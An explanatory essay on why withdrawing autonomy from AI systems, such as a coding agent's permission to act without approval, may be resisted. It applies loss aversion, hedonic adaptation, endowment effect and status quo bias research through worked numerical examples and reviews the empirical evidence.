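# Why AI autonomy may be hard to take back: hedonic adaptation, loss aversion and the evidence from real withdrawals

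## What is the argument, and how is it supposed to work?

AI autonomy is the range of actions an AI system may take without a person approving each one. Withdrawal means taking back a model, an AI service or a permission to act that users already have. Many plans for introducing AI safely rely on being able to give a system more autonomy, watch what happens, and withdraw some of it if problems appear. According to an argument from the psychology of loss, withdrawal becomes harder as people use the system, because they resist losing a benefit they have grown used to more than they would have minded never getting it.

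Suppose a software team uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on a developer's machine. At first the agent asks before each action, but the team finds the questions tiresome and lets it act alone. A year later the security department learns of a flaw that makes unsupervised work riskier than anyone had thought, and it wants the agent to ask for approval again. The developers object, even though they used to work that way without complaint.

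The first half of this story has already happened to users of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent. By default, the agent used to ask for approval of every file write and shell command (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so that an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it rates as risky. One reason Anthropic gave was that users approved 97% of the prompts anyway (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). According to *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

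Returning to approval would be technically trivial, since a user can change modes with a keystroke and an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. If teams resisted, it would be for reasons other than technical difficulty.

The argument about withdrawal assumes that taking autonomy back would make people safer, and addresses only whether they would do it. In practice somebody has to estimate the safety benefit first, and for routine approval prompts it may be small or even negative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers review an agent's commands and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

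### Why so much rests on being able to go back

The same pattern matters more when an AI system does more than save someone five hours a week and could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning harm to very many people or a lasting loss of human control. Developers and governments can't learn about such harms by letting them happen a few times, so they extend AI's autonomy in small steps and defend each step partly by saying that they can reverse it.

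Some invented numbers show how much that defence depends on the firm's willingness to withdraw a permission. Suppose a new permission has a 10% chance of proving dangerous, and that warning signs would appear in time. If the firm is certain to withdraw the permission when it sees them, the risk is tolerable. If there is only an even chance that it will, the firm has accepted a 5% chance of knowingly running a dangerous system. Ten independent steps of this kind, each of which looks modest and is justified by the same promise to reverse, leave a 40% chance that at least one dangerous permission stays in place.

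### The four links

The argument is a chain, and it fails if any link fails.

1. Users adapt. What felt like a gift in the first week becomes an ordinary working day. Evidence against this would be users who, after a year, still enjoy the saved time as much as they did at the start.
2. Their reference point moves. The reference point is the state a person treats as normal, against which changes count as gains or losses. This link breaks if long-time users still think of step-by-step approval as the normal state and of the agent's autonomy as an extra.
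3. They feel the removal as a loss, and not as a forgone gain, which is a benefit that someone never had and does not receive. It would count against this if users with the permission asked no more to give it up than comparable people without it would ask to go without.
4. The feeling changes what firms or governments decide. If managers withdrew permissions at the same level of danger whether or not their staff had grown used to them, the developers' displeasure would be real and harmless.

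The last link, from displeasure to decisions, needs its own support because the people who feel a loss are often not the people who decide. A security department that never used the agent, for example, has nothing to miss. Users' displeasure has to affect the decision through complaints, resignations, cancelled subscriptions or a manager's own habits. It may also delay a withdrawal rather than prevent it. *Loss Aversion in a Consumption/Savings Model* (Bowman, Minehart and Rabin, 1994) shows in a model that people whose income is uncertain enough resist cutting their consumption. *Consumption and Portfolio Choice Under Loss Aversion and Endogenous Updating* derives a similar result for people whose reference level keeps updating, who put off painful cuts after a drop in wealth. If a firm agrees to restore approval but waits until next quarter, the dangerous system keeps running until then.

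The argument also tacitly assumes that people don't foresee their own attachment. A firm that foresaw it could take the future resistance into account when deciding whether to grant a permission, and might decline to grant it. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, cite evidence that people typically underestimate how attached they will become to objects they do not yet have. If the same holds for permissions, a firm can sincerely promise to withdraw one and later be more reluctant to do so than it expected.

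### A model, AI help, or a permission

"Taking the AI away" can mean three quite different things.

When a provider retires a model, users get another one, often more capable. They lose only what was specific to the old model, such as its tone, its habits and the prompts they had tuned to it. One example is OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

If an organisation loses AI help altogether, its staff go back to doing the work by hand or with older software, and it loses output as well as convenience. Much of the resistance is then likely to reflect real losses, because the work still has to get done and the people who knew the old way may have left.

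A withdrawal can also leave the model in place but remove its permission to act alone. A coding agent, for example, might write the same code as before, but with a person approving each step. Users lose time and uninterrupted attention. This kind of withdrawal matters most for safety plans, because most proposals for human oversight amount to limits on what a system may do without asking. It is also the least like the laboratory experiments on loss, in which people typically give up a mug or a pen. Evidence about the loss of a beloved chatbot applies only partly to permissions, because users don't grieve when an agent can no longer run shell commands unattended.

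### Adaptation, loss aversion, endowment and status quo

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the pleasure or pain of a change as people get used to it. It can happen through a shift in what feels neutral or through desensitisation, and the argument depends on the shift. Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate the difference with a prisoner. When he arrives, he is miserable in a seven-foot cell, and a nine-foot cell would seem hardly better. If his neutral point shifts to seven feet, he becomes less miserable but more sensitive to differences near that size, so he now cares a good deal about the extra two feet. If he is desensitised instead, he stops caring about either cell.

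The same distinction applies to the developers. If their neutral point has moved, the saved hours no longer please them, but losing those hours would hurt. If they are desensitised, they would care little about either. A survey showing that enthusiasm for the agent has faded is consistent with both explanations, so it cannot establish the argument by itself.

Adaptation also does not always occur. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a study of people living beside a new highway. The share who said they would never adjust to the noise rose from 30% in the fourth month to 52% in the sixteenth. The later review *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* reports wide agreement that lasting changes in happiness do occur.

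Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The ratio of the two weights is λ (lambda). Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, put it at about 2 for small and moderate sums of money, a figure that other researchers dispute. Adaptation shifts the reference point over time, whereas loss aversion describes how heavily a loss from that point weighs at a single moment.

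The endowment effect is people's tendency to ask more to give up a thing they have than they would have paid to get it (their willingness to accept exceeds their willingness to pay). In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues report, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while buyers offered $2.87. A third group, the "choosers", had no mug and could take either a mug or cash. They valued the mug at $3.12. Owners and choosers faced the same options, so the gap between them comes from already having the mug. In a related experiment, students who had received a pen were more likely to prefer it to chocolate, but they did not rate the pen as more attractive than other students did, so owning a thing seems to increase the pain of giving it up more than it increases how much people like it.

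Two findings suggest that this may also apply to permissions, even though nobody owns them. Strahilevitz and Loewenstein (1998), in *The Effect of Ownership History on the Valuation of Objects*, found that people value an object more the longer they have had it. Wolf, Arkes and Muhanna (2008), in *Power of touch*, found that people also value an object more the longer they handle it, even when it is not theirs, and attributed this to a feeling of ownership. A developer who has run an agent unattended for a year may well have a similar feeling about its permissions, though a software setting is quite different from a physical object like a coffee mug.

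Status quo bias is the tendency to favour an option because it is the current one. Kahneman and colleagues describe a survey of Californian electricity customers. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% ranked their own combination of service and price first, and only 5.7% preferred less reliable service at a 30% discount. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3% ranked their own combination first, and 5.8% preferred more reliable service at a 30% higher price. Loss aversion could explain these results, but Kahneman and colleagues could not rule out, for this survey, that customers with frequent outages had learned to cope.

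Status quo bias can also arise without any felt loss, simply because people are reluctant to open a settings menu. It favors whichever setting is the default, so in Claude Code it favored human oversight while approval was the default and has favored the agent's autonomy since August 2026.

Two other sources of resistance are easy to mistake for hedonic adaptation and loss aversion. Switching cost is the time, money and effort needed to change from one tool or way of working to another. Reactance is the resistance people put up when someone takes away a freedom or choice, regardless of what it was worth. A developer who objects to needing approval again may be loss-averse, may face a week of rebuilding scripts, or may be annoyed at being given the order.

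### The value function and the moving reference point

The mathematics comes from prospect theory, the account of choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. As Kahneman and Tversky (1984) restate it, the theory starts from the premise that people think of modest outcomes as gains and losses rather than as levels of total wealth. In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) extended the idea from gambles to ordinary choices and noted that changing the reference point often reverses a preference.

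Let x be what a person has and r the reference point. In its simplest form the value function is:

- value = x − r, when x is at or above r
- value = λ(x − r), when x is below r

With λ = 2, falling three hours short of normal feels twice as bad as getting three extra hours feels good. The full function also flattens as gains and losses grow, so going from a $100 loss to a $200 loss feels like a bigger change than adding $100 to a much larger loss. The straight-line version leaves this out to keep the arithmetic simple.

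The reference point then needs a rule of motion. Frederick and Loewenstein give one that economists have used widely. In each period r moves a fixed fraction a of the way from where it was towards what the person last experienced:

new r = old r + a × (last experience − old r)

They illustrate it with an encyclopedia salesman whose reference point moves halfway toward that day's sales every day. After a long run of three sales a day, a day with five feels like a gain of two. Later that week he sells twelve in one day and four the next. The day after that, five sales feel like a loss of one, because his reference point has risen to six.

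They also list cases the rule gets wrong. Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917 seem to have kept comparing their lives with their old wealth for decades, although under the rule they should have adjusted. Conversely, a Christmas bonus probably does not make January's ordinary salary feel like a cut. People evidently use some experiences as a standard and not others, and recency only partly determines which.

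### The example worked through

Suppose the coding agent's autonomy saves g = 5 hours a week compared with approving each step. Before the grant, r is zero because nobody is used to the saving. If r then closes 20% of the remaining gap to g each month, a rate chosen for illustration, r = 5 × (1 − 0.8^t) after t months. That is 2.44 hours after three months and 4.66 after twelve.

Now the security department proposes to restore approval. Keeping the permission gives the team 5 hours against a normal of r, which it values at 5 − r. Withdrawal gives it zero hours against the same normal, a loss valued at −λr. The difference between the two is

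g + (λ − 1)r

and the team accepts withdrawal only if the safety benefit, expressed in the same hours a week, is larger than this. An unbiased chooser has λ = 1, so the second term vanishes and the threshold is always 5 hours.

| Months since the grant | Reference point r | Threshold, λ = 2 | Threshold, λ = 1.3 | Threshold, λ = 2, danger felt as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
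| 3 | 2.44 | 7.44 | 5.73 | 3.72 |
| 6 | 3.69 | 8.69 | 6.11 | 4.34 |
| 12 | 4.66 | 9.66 | 6.40 | 4.83 |

With λ = 2, the safety benefit needed to justify withdrawal nearly doubles within a year, even though the agent saves exactly as much time as on the first day. With λ = 1.3, the required benefit rises by little more than a quarter. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the true value of λ.

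The bias leads to a wrong decision when a danger's expected cost falls between the two thresholds. A danger with an expected cost of 50 hours a week exceeds both, so either team would give up the five saved hours to avoid it. But suppose a failure would cost 10,000 hours of work and has a 0.07% chance of happening in any given week, for an expected cost of 7 hours a week. The unbiased team would withdraw the permission, and so would the loss-averse team in its first two months, but after a year the loss-averse team would keep it. Warnings of catastrophe also tend to involve a large harm with a small and contested probability, so the argument can matter for them even though no one would knowingly accept a catastrophe for the sake of convenience.

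The calculation holds g fixed, but a real team reorganises its work around the agent, so after a year it may lose more than 5 hours by returning to approval. Part of any rise in resistance would then be justified. The calculation also describes a single moment. Once approval is back, r drifts down again by the same rule and the extra term shrinks with it, so a manager who foresaw this would give that term little weight in a decision meant to last for years. The argument therefore assumes that decision-makers are somewhat short-sighted as well as loss-averse.

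### When the danger itself counts as a loss

So far the safety benefit has been counted as a gain, with a weight of one. The result reverses if the team instead regards a safe system as normal. Leaving the dangerous permission in place is then a loss, so the danger also gets the weight λ. The team withdraws the permission if λ times the safety benefit exceeds g + (λ − 1)r. At twelve months with λ = 2, the safety benefit must exceed 9.66 ÷ 2, or 4.83 hours.

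That is below the 5 hours an unbiased chooser would require, so loss aversion now slightly favours withdrawal. The effect is strongest at the outset, when a danger worth just over 2.5 hours a week would be enough to refuse the permission, and it weakens as users grow attached. Since r never exceeds g, the threshold in this version never rises above 5. Loss aversion therefore predicts that people will cling to AI autonomy only if they feel the lost convenience as a loss and the danger as something milder.

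People can feel new risks as heavy losses. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which shoppers considered a $10 can of insecticide that caused two types of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 cans sold. Those without children would pay $3.78 on average to remove both risks. When asked instead what discount they would need to accept one more injury of each type per 10,000 cans, 77% said they would not buy the product at any price. That gap is far larger than loss aversion of λ = 2 can produce. Kahneman and colleagues think it arises because people feel more responsible for taking on a risk than for failing to reduce one they already run.

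Before the grant, letting an AI agent act alone means taking on a risk, while a year later it means failing to reduce one, which weighs much less. People may also get used to the danger. Matthey (2008) proposes a model of reference-dependent preferences that accounts for why people accept risks more as they get used to them. Suppose the team has known about the danger since the day of the grant and has adapted to it at the same 20% a month. The twelve-month threshold then rises back from 4.83 to about 9.0 hours. A newly discovered flaw should therefore be much easier to act on than an equally bad risk that everyone has lived with for a year.

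### Reference points that follow expectations

In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) argue that the reference point is what a person recently expected to have, whereas under the adaptation rule it is what she has got used to having. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, whatever she earned before. Someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, although neither owned anything. Shopkeepers do not feel a loss when they sell stock, because they expected to sell it. On this view, the mug experiments worked because students who had just received a mug assumed they would keep it.

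Applying the model to a revocable permission requires a small inference. If users believe the permission will still be in force with probability q, then q × g replaces r in the formula. With λ = 2, users who are certain it will continue (q = 1) have a threshold of 10 hours, and those who think it equally likely to continue or end (q = 0.5) have a threshold of 7.5 hours. Users who are sure it ends this week (q = 0) have a threshold of 5 hours, the same as an unbiased chooser's, however long they have enjoyed the permission. A permission that people know to be temporary should therefore shift their reference point less.

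Users need to believe early on that approval may return if that belief is to soften the loss. Kőszegi and Rabin hold that people judge outcomes against the expectations they held in the recent past. Someone who has long expected $100 and learns five minutes beforehand that it will not arrive still feels the loss when the moment comes. By the same reasoning, a week's notice that approval is returning would do little for users who had spent a year assuming it never would.

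Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, within a range of prices, a shopper prefers to buy shoes if she expected to buy them and prefers not to if she didn't. Similarly, suppose a warning puts the danger of a permission at the equivalent of 7 hours a week. If everyone expects the permission to survive such a warning, the threshold for withdrawing it is 10 hours, so the firm keeps it. If everyone expects the firm to withdraw it, the threshold is 5 hours, so the firm does. When nothing is uncertain and the person can choose her plan in advance, the model predicts that she will pick the plan with the highest plain value, and loss aversion does not affect her choice. A firm would be close to that case if it decided how to respond to warnings before granting the permission and its staff believed it would follow through.

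The evidence on whether people work this way is mixed. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a field experiment with sports-card collectors, in which novices showed the endowment effect and experienced traders, who presumably expect to part with their cards, showed much less of it. Data on unemployment benefits point the other way. *Reference-Dependent Job Search* (DellaVigna, Lindner and colleagues, 2016) studied a 2005 Hungarian reform that replaced a constant 270-day benefit with one that was higher for the first 90 days and lower for the next 180, with about the same total. From day 270 both groups received essentially the same lower assistance, so a worker who looked only at present and future income would have searched equally hard under either system. But people under the old system, whose benefits had fallen by more, found jobs faster around the cut and for a couple of months afterwards.

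DellaVigna and colleagues found that their data fit a model in which the reference point is average income over roughly the previous six months. A model with forward-looking expectations did not fit. The six-month model also worked only if the workers were impatient, which matches the short-sightedness that the coding example required. If r were a simple six-month average, it would reach the full 5 hours after half a year, sooner than under the 20% rule.

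The Hungarian benefits had a fixed end date set by law, yet people seem to have got used to them. This suggests that an expiry date alone may not keep users from becoming attached to an AI's autonomy. But losing income is harsher than going back to approval prompts, and people may be more likely to expect the end of a permission that comes up for renewal every month than of one with a single distant end date. Auto mode in Claude Code has no end date, and Anthropic introduced it as the new default, so its users have reason to treat it as normal whether their reference points follow experience or expectation.

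## How solid are loss aversion, the endowment effect and status quo bias?

The coding-agent example uses two values for the loss-aversion coefficient λ, 2 and 1.3, and published research supports both. The choice of value strongly affects how much a year of use increases a team's resistance to withdrawal. Few researchers dispute that owners usually ask more than buyers offer, or that people tend to stay with the current option. They disagree about how large loss aversion is and whether it explains these patterns at all.

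### The mug markets

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested how ownership affects trading. In the first experiment, 44 Cornell students first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum, different for each student. They traded almost exactly as often as theory predicted. Every second student then received a coffee mug that cost $6 at the campus bookstore, and the class traded mugs in four markets under the same rules. Since chance had decided who got a mug, theory predicted about 11 trades in each market, but the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2. The median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

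Students who misunderstood the forms, disliked the bother of trading or haggled out of habit would also have traded too few tokens, so the token results rule out those explanations. Kahneman and colleagues also removed any motive to bluff by telling another 59 students that a random draw would set the price. Owners still asked a median of $5.75, and buyers offered $2.25.

The same pattern appears without money. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch that Kahneman and colleagues describe, students received either a mug or a Swiss chocolate bar and could swap it for the other. Among students given a free choice between the two, 56% picked the mug. But 89% of those who started with a mug kept it, and only 10% of those who started with chocolate swapped it for a mug.

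Comparing owners with the choosers, who picked between a mug and cash, gives a rough value of λ. In the simple value function, a chooser gains a mug worth m, so she is indifferent when the cash also equals m. An owner who sells loses the mug, which weighs λm, so she asks for λm. The owner's price divided by the chooser's is therefore λ. The medians of $7.12 and $3.12 give about 2.3. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 117 students at another university, owners asked $7.00 and choosers $3.50, which gives 2.0. Both figures are too high if anything besides loss aversion widened the gap.

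Kahneman and colleagues' data mostly support their view that students showed no sign of learning to ignore ownership as they kept trading. In one experiment with five successive mug markets, the ratio of owners' to buyers' median prices did fall from 3.8 to 1.8, though the students still made fewer than half of the expected trades. In a similar experiment with pens, the ratio never fell below 5.

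### Choosing what is already there

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 people, mostly MBA students, a series of hypothetical decisions. Some saw every option as new, while others saw the same options with one described as the existing arrangement. In a question about dividing a budget, 18% chose a 70–30 split when all the options were new, and 52% chose it when it was the existing split.

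The combined answers to all the questions fit a simple rule. If a share N of people would choose an option when everything is new, about 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83N choose it when a different option is the status quo. Between two equally popular options, the current one wins by about 59% to 41%. An option that everyone would choose anyway gains nothing from being the status quo. The bias is large enough to tilt a close decision about an AI permission, but it should matter much less if nearly everyone considering the question afresh would withdraw the permission.

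One of the questions resembles giving up a convenience. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a newer, better located one, with the new landlord paying the moving costs. Those who started in the older building would pay a premium averaging 10.1% of the rent for the newer one, measured on a base comparable to the discount. Those who started in the newer building wanted 22.4% off to go back. The ratio is again about 2, although the choice was hypothetical.

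A similar gap can appear with intangible rights such as the right to sue, which is much more like a software permission than a mug is. In their 1991 review, Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment on two kinds of car insurance, a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue and a more expensive one with the full right. When the cheaper policy was the default, 23% of participants would pay extra for the full right, but 53% kept the full right when it was the default.

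Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real choices of health plan by Harvard employees. In 1980 most employees belonged to the same Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, and better-liked alternatives later appeared or grew. By 1986, 22.7% of recent enrollees aged 42 to 51 chose the old plan, compared with 43.1% of those the same age who had enrolled before 1980. In most years fewer than 4% of employees changed plans. Some long-standing members surely had good reasons to stay, such as a doctor they trusted, so only part of the difference is bias.

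The questionnaire results have held up fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the original scenarios in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans recruited online, and found strong support for the bias in three of them, including the budget question.

### Electricity customers

*Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991) reports the Californian survey in which customers with reliable electricity and customers with unreliable electricity each preferred the service they had. Of the older studies, its situation is the closest to that of a team losing an agent's autonomy, because the customers had lived with their level of reliability for some time, whereas the mug owners had received their mugs minutes earlier.

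But the customers resisted change in both directions, even towards better service at a higher price. Loss aversion can explain this if they felt the higher bill as a loss, but habit explains it just as well. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that people cling to a convenience more than to any other part of their current arrangement.

Later research on electricity customers gives more weight to habit and inattention. In *Power to Choose*, Hortaçsu, Madanizadeh and Puller (2017) studied Texas households that were free to change supplier. The households rarely searched for alternatives and favoured the incumbent company's brand, tendencies that don't require anyone to feel a loss.

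Inertia can even help a withdrawal succeed. In a large randomised trial, Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2017), in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, invited some households to join a plan whose electricity price varied with the time of day, and enrolled others automatically. Far more of the automatically enrolled households ended up on the plan, although they could leave with a phone call. Once the plan was the default, inertia helped keep households on it. A company that made approval prompts the default again might benefit from the same inertia, unless its users disliked the prompts enough to change the setting back.

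### How large is λ?

For years, researchers typically used 2.25 for λ. That number comes from a 1992 study in which Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between lotteries, with no real money at stake. Two meta-analyses have since pooled much more evidence, and they disagree. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) found a value of 1.31.

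Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted as an estimate. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the larger study, describes both methods. Brown and colleagues collected the values of λ that other researchers had reported from laboratory gambles, field experiments, share prices and television game shows, regardless of which model had produced them. Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments on gambles that could end in either a gain or a loss, and only where they could get the raw data. They fitted the same model to all the data, which gave them 19 estimates from 17 articles.

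Using a single model matters because λ does not mean the same thing in every model. To capture the way value flattens out, researchers often raise a gain to a power α and a loss to a power β. A loss of x then weighs λx^β and a gain of x weighs x^α, so the ratio between them is

λ × x^(β − α)

If the two powers are equal, x drops out and λ is the weight of a loss relative to a gain. If they differ, λ depends on the unit of money. For someone with α = 0.8, β = 0.9 and λ = 2 when the sums are in dollars, a $100 loss weighs about 3.2 times as much as a $100 gain. A researcher who recorded the same choices in cents would report a λ of about 1.3. Walasek and colleagues avoided this problem by making the two powers equal throughout. In the larger collection, 302 estimates are based on power functions of this kind, and the powers are equal in only 190 of them.

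The median estimate in the larger collection is 1.69, lower than the mean, because a few very high values pull the mean up. Individual studies show the same skew. In 85 cases where both the mean and the median λ of participants were reported, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. The typical person is evidently much less loss-averse than the mean suggests, while a few people are extremely loss-averse. Those few may complain the loudest when a firm withdraws a permission.

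Most of this evidence concerns money. Brown and colleagues left out studies that compared owners' and buyers' prices because many were not designed to estimate λ. An older meta-analysis by Neumann and Böckenholt, which Brown and colleagues summarise, may be a better guide to everyday products. It pooled 109 estimates from studies of consumers' brand choices and found a λ of 1.49 in its basic model and 1.73 in a fuller one.

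Some researchers doubt that such estimates measure a stable trait. In 2015 Walasek and Stewart reported that they could make loss aversion disappear or reverse by changing the range of gains and losses in a set of 50/50 gambles. André and De Langhe (2021) replied that the pattern came from how the estimates behave and did not show that loss aversion itself disappears. The rejoinder, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced*, maintained that the range does affect which gambles people accept, and concluded that estimates of λ are not a reliable measure of loss aversion. Either way, a λ estimated from one set of gambles is a poor guide to another setting.

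### Could procedure or inertia explain the results?

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, attribute the reluctance to trade to the way researchers run the experiments. A student given a mug by an experimenter may regard it as a gift or guess that it is the better of the two items. The reluctance disappeared when Plott and Zeiler removed such cues from the procedures, and it returned when they went back to the traditional ones.

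The token markets do not rule out this objection, because people have no reason to treat a token with a printed cash value as a gift or to wonder about its quality. The objection weakens the case that loss aversion causes the effect. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to withdraw an AI permission, because the same cues are common in workplaces. An employer that rolls out a coding agent and encourages staff to use it signals that the agent is valuable and that they may keep it.

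David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that the endowment effect may just be a case of status quo bias, since an owner who keeps a mug is doing nothing, and that people may stick with the status quo because they have no clear reason to change. On this view, loss aversion adds nothing to the explanation. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) reviews this criticism and finds much of the evidence for loss aversion weak or ambiguous. To Collins, the evidence from risky bets seems somewhat better, but mainly when the stakes are large enough to matter and rejecting the bet is not the status quo.

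The mug prices can partly test whether inertia explains the results. Inertia should make buyers hold on to their money as firmly as owners hold on to their mugs. In the first experiment with choosers, owners asked $4.00 more than choosers did, while buyers offered only 25 cents less, a difference that inertia alone doesn't easily explain. In the repeat, however, owners asked twice the choosers' price and buyers offered $2.00, a little over half the choosers' price, which is close to what we would expect from inertia. Both inertia and loss aversion probably contribute, in proportions that vary between experiments.

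Whether inertia or loss aversion dominates matters in practice. Developers who are merely inert would be slow to turn approval prompts back on themselves, but would accept them if an administrator did it. Loss-averse developers would object even then. The argument that autonomy is hard to take back depends on people resisting a change imposed on them, because someone other than the user usually decides to withdraw a permission.

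### Does attachment grow with time?

The argument also requires resistance to grow the longer people use the system. Kahneman and colleagues found an "instant endowment effect" within minutes of giving students mugs. The main evidence that the effect then grows comes from Strahilevitz and Loewenstein's experiments with small objects, in which people valued an object more the longer they had owned it.

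If most of the effect comes at once, the worked example has the timing wrong. In the example, the reference point rises over many months, so an early withdrawal meets little extra resistance. With an instant effect, the team would be nearly as reluctant to give up the permission after a week as after a year, and a short trial period would do less to keep it revocable than the example suggests.

Kahneman and colleagues note that people may also grow fond of something they have had for a long time, or learn to get more out of it. The stronger attachment that comes from such learning is justified, but it is hard to distinguish from bias in field data such as those on the Harvard health plans.

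### Traders, managers and firms

Experienced decision makers might be immune to these biases, as the experienced sports-card traders largely were. The economist John List, who ran the sports-card experiments, later found that experienced card traders also readily swapped mugs and chocolate bars. This suggests that they had learned a general habit of letting things go, rather than simply seeing the cards as stock for resale.

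Managers rarely get that kind of practice with AI permissions. A card trader gives things up every week, but a firm may withdraw a major permission only once in several years. The firm also holds the permission for use rather than for trade, much like a student with a mug.

A firm has one advantage over the student because it can put a price on things. Kahneman and colleagues argue that loss aversion needs some ambiguity about value. Nobody feels a loss in trading a $5 bill for $6, because the gain cancels the loss. If a firm can express both the hours an agent saves and the damage it might do in dollars, the decision looks more like trading tokens. The hours are easy to price, but the chance of a rare and serious failure usually isn't, so much of the ambiguity will remain in the cases that matter most for safety.

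There is little direct evidence on firms. Kahneman and colleagues predicted that firms would be reluctant to part with divisions, plants and product lines that they would never consider buying, and observed that share prices often rise when firms sell them. They also mentioned older airlines that had to carry three pilots on planes that newer airlines flew with two. These examples are consistent with the theory but don't test it. A labour contract, for instance, is enough to explain the third pilot without loss aversion.

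Some of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students played managers and officials. As water commissioners in a drought, they had to divide water between a town and nearby farmers. Each learned that a predecessor had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, and their average allocations to the town were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. Students who saw the highest past figure therefore gave the town 47,000 acre-feet more than those who saw the lowest, about a quarter of the difference between the two figures, although they also had plenty of information about how much water each side needed.

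The students played airline executives who leased planes for one year and then for the next. In one version, 87% leased a large fleet in the first year if the forecast was good. When the forecast was bad in the first year and good in the second, only 66% leased a large fleet in the second year, even though changing the lease cost nothing. Other versions gave mixed results, and one showed a weak effect in the opposite direction.

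If last year's allocation can act as a reference point for a student playing an official, a budget or headcount target can plausibly do the same for a real manager. Suppose an engineering department cuts two posts because its agent saves so many hours, and the saving is built into the next annual plan. Restoring the approval requirement would then put the manager over budget. She may resist even if her own λ is 1, because she has to answer for the shortfall, while the danger from the agent's autonomy falls on the whole firm or on outsiders. Organisations can therefore become attached to AI autonomy even if no individual is biased. The same mechanism can favour restoring approval if the manager also has to answer for the number of security incidents, because the danger then counts as a shortfall against her targets too.

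### A range for λ, and when the effect shrinks

A defensible range for λ is 1.3 to 2.0. The lower end is Walasek and colleagues' estimate, and the upper end is close to Brown and colleagues' mean. A middle value of about 1.7 matches the median of the larger collection and the fuller model of brand choice. With that value, the team in the coding-agent example would withdraw autonomy after a year only if the safety benefit reached about 8.3 hours a week, compared with 5 for an unbiased team. None of these estimates come from studies of AI permissions, so the true figure there could lie outside the range.

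Resistance should be weaker when users can get something nearly as good. Kahneman and colleagues expect no reluctance to sell when the owner can easily buy a perfect substitute for less. An agent that asks only before its riskiest actions is a fairly close substitute for one that never asks, so a team with a fully autonomous agent should accept that change more readily than a return to approving every step.

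People also seem more willing to switch when the new arrangement resembles the old one. When Blue Cross/Blue Shield offered Harvard employees a cheaper version of its plan, with higher deductibles, 466 members of the old plan moved to it at the first opportunity. Very few people moved to the other insurers, even though new employees liked several of those plans better.

Permissions that nobody has used yet should be the easiest to cancel. In informal pilot experiments, Kahneman and colleagues had the impression that the endowment effect was more consistent when they handed a student an object than when they promised it for later. A firm with doubts about a new permission would therefore do well to raise them between announcing it and switching it on.

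## Do people come to treat AI help as normal?

If the first two links of the argument hold, users will gradually stop noticing the benefit of an AI permission after their firm switches it on, and will come to see that benefit as normal. The cleanest test would follow the same people for a year and ask them each month how much they enjoy the saved time and which way of working they consider normal. Nobody seems to have done this with AI users. Most of the available evidence comes from people who agreed or refused to go without AI, and from records of how much users let AI do.

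Many users have had time to adapt. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who had worked with coding agents for a median of 12 months. In the worked example, the reference point moved more than nine-tenths of the way to the new normal within a year.

In the same survey, though, 72% of developers said that agents made coding more enjoyable, so most of them still seem to notice the benefit. The survey can't rule out some fading, because Wu and colleagues did not ask how much the developers had enjoyed the agents at the start.

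### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found out by accident how reluctant developers had become to work without AI. Its early 2025 study found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, a figure now outdated because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second study in August 2025, but by February 2026 it had concluded that the new data were an unreliable measure of productivity, mainly because too many developers did not want to work without AI.

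The second study covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR paid them $50 an hour and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

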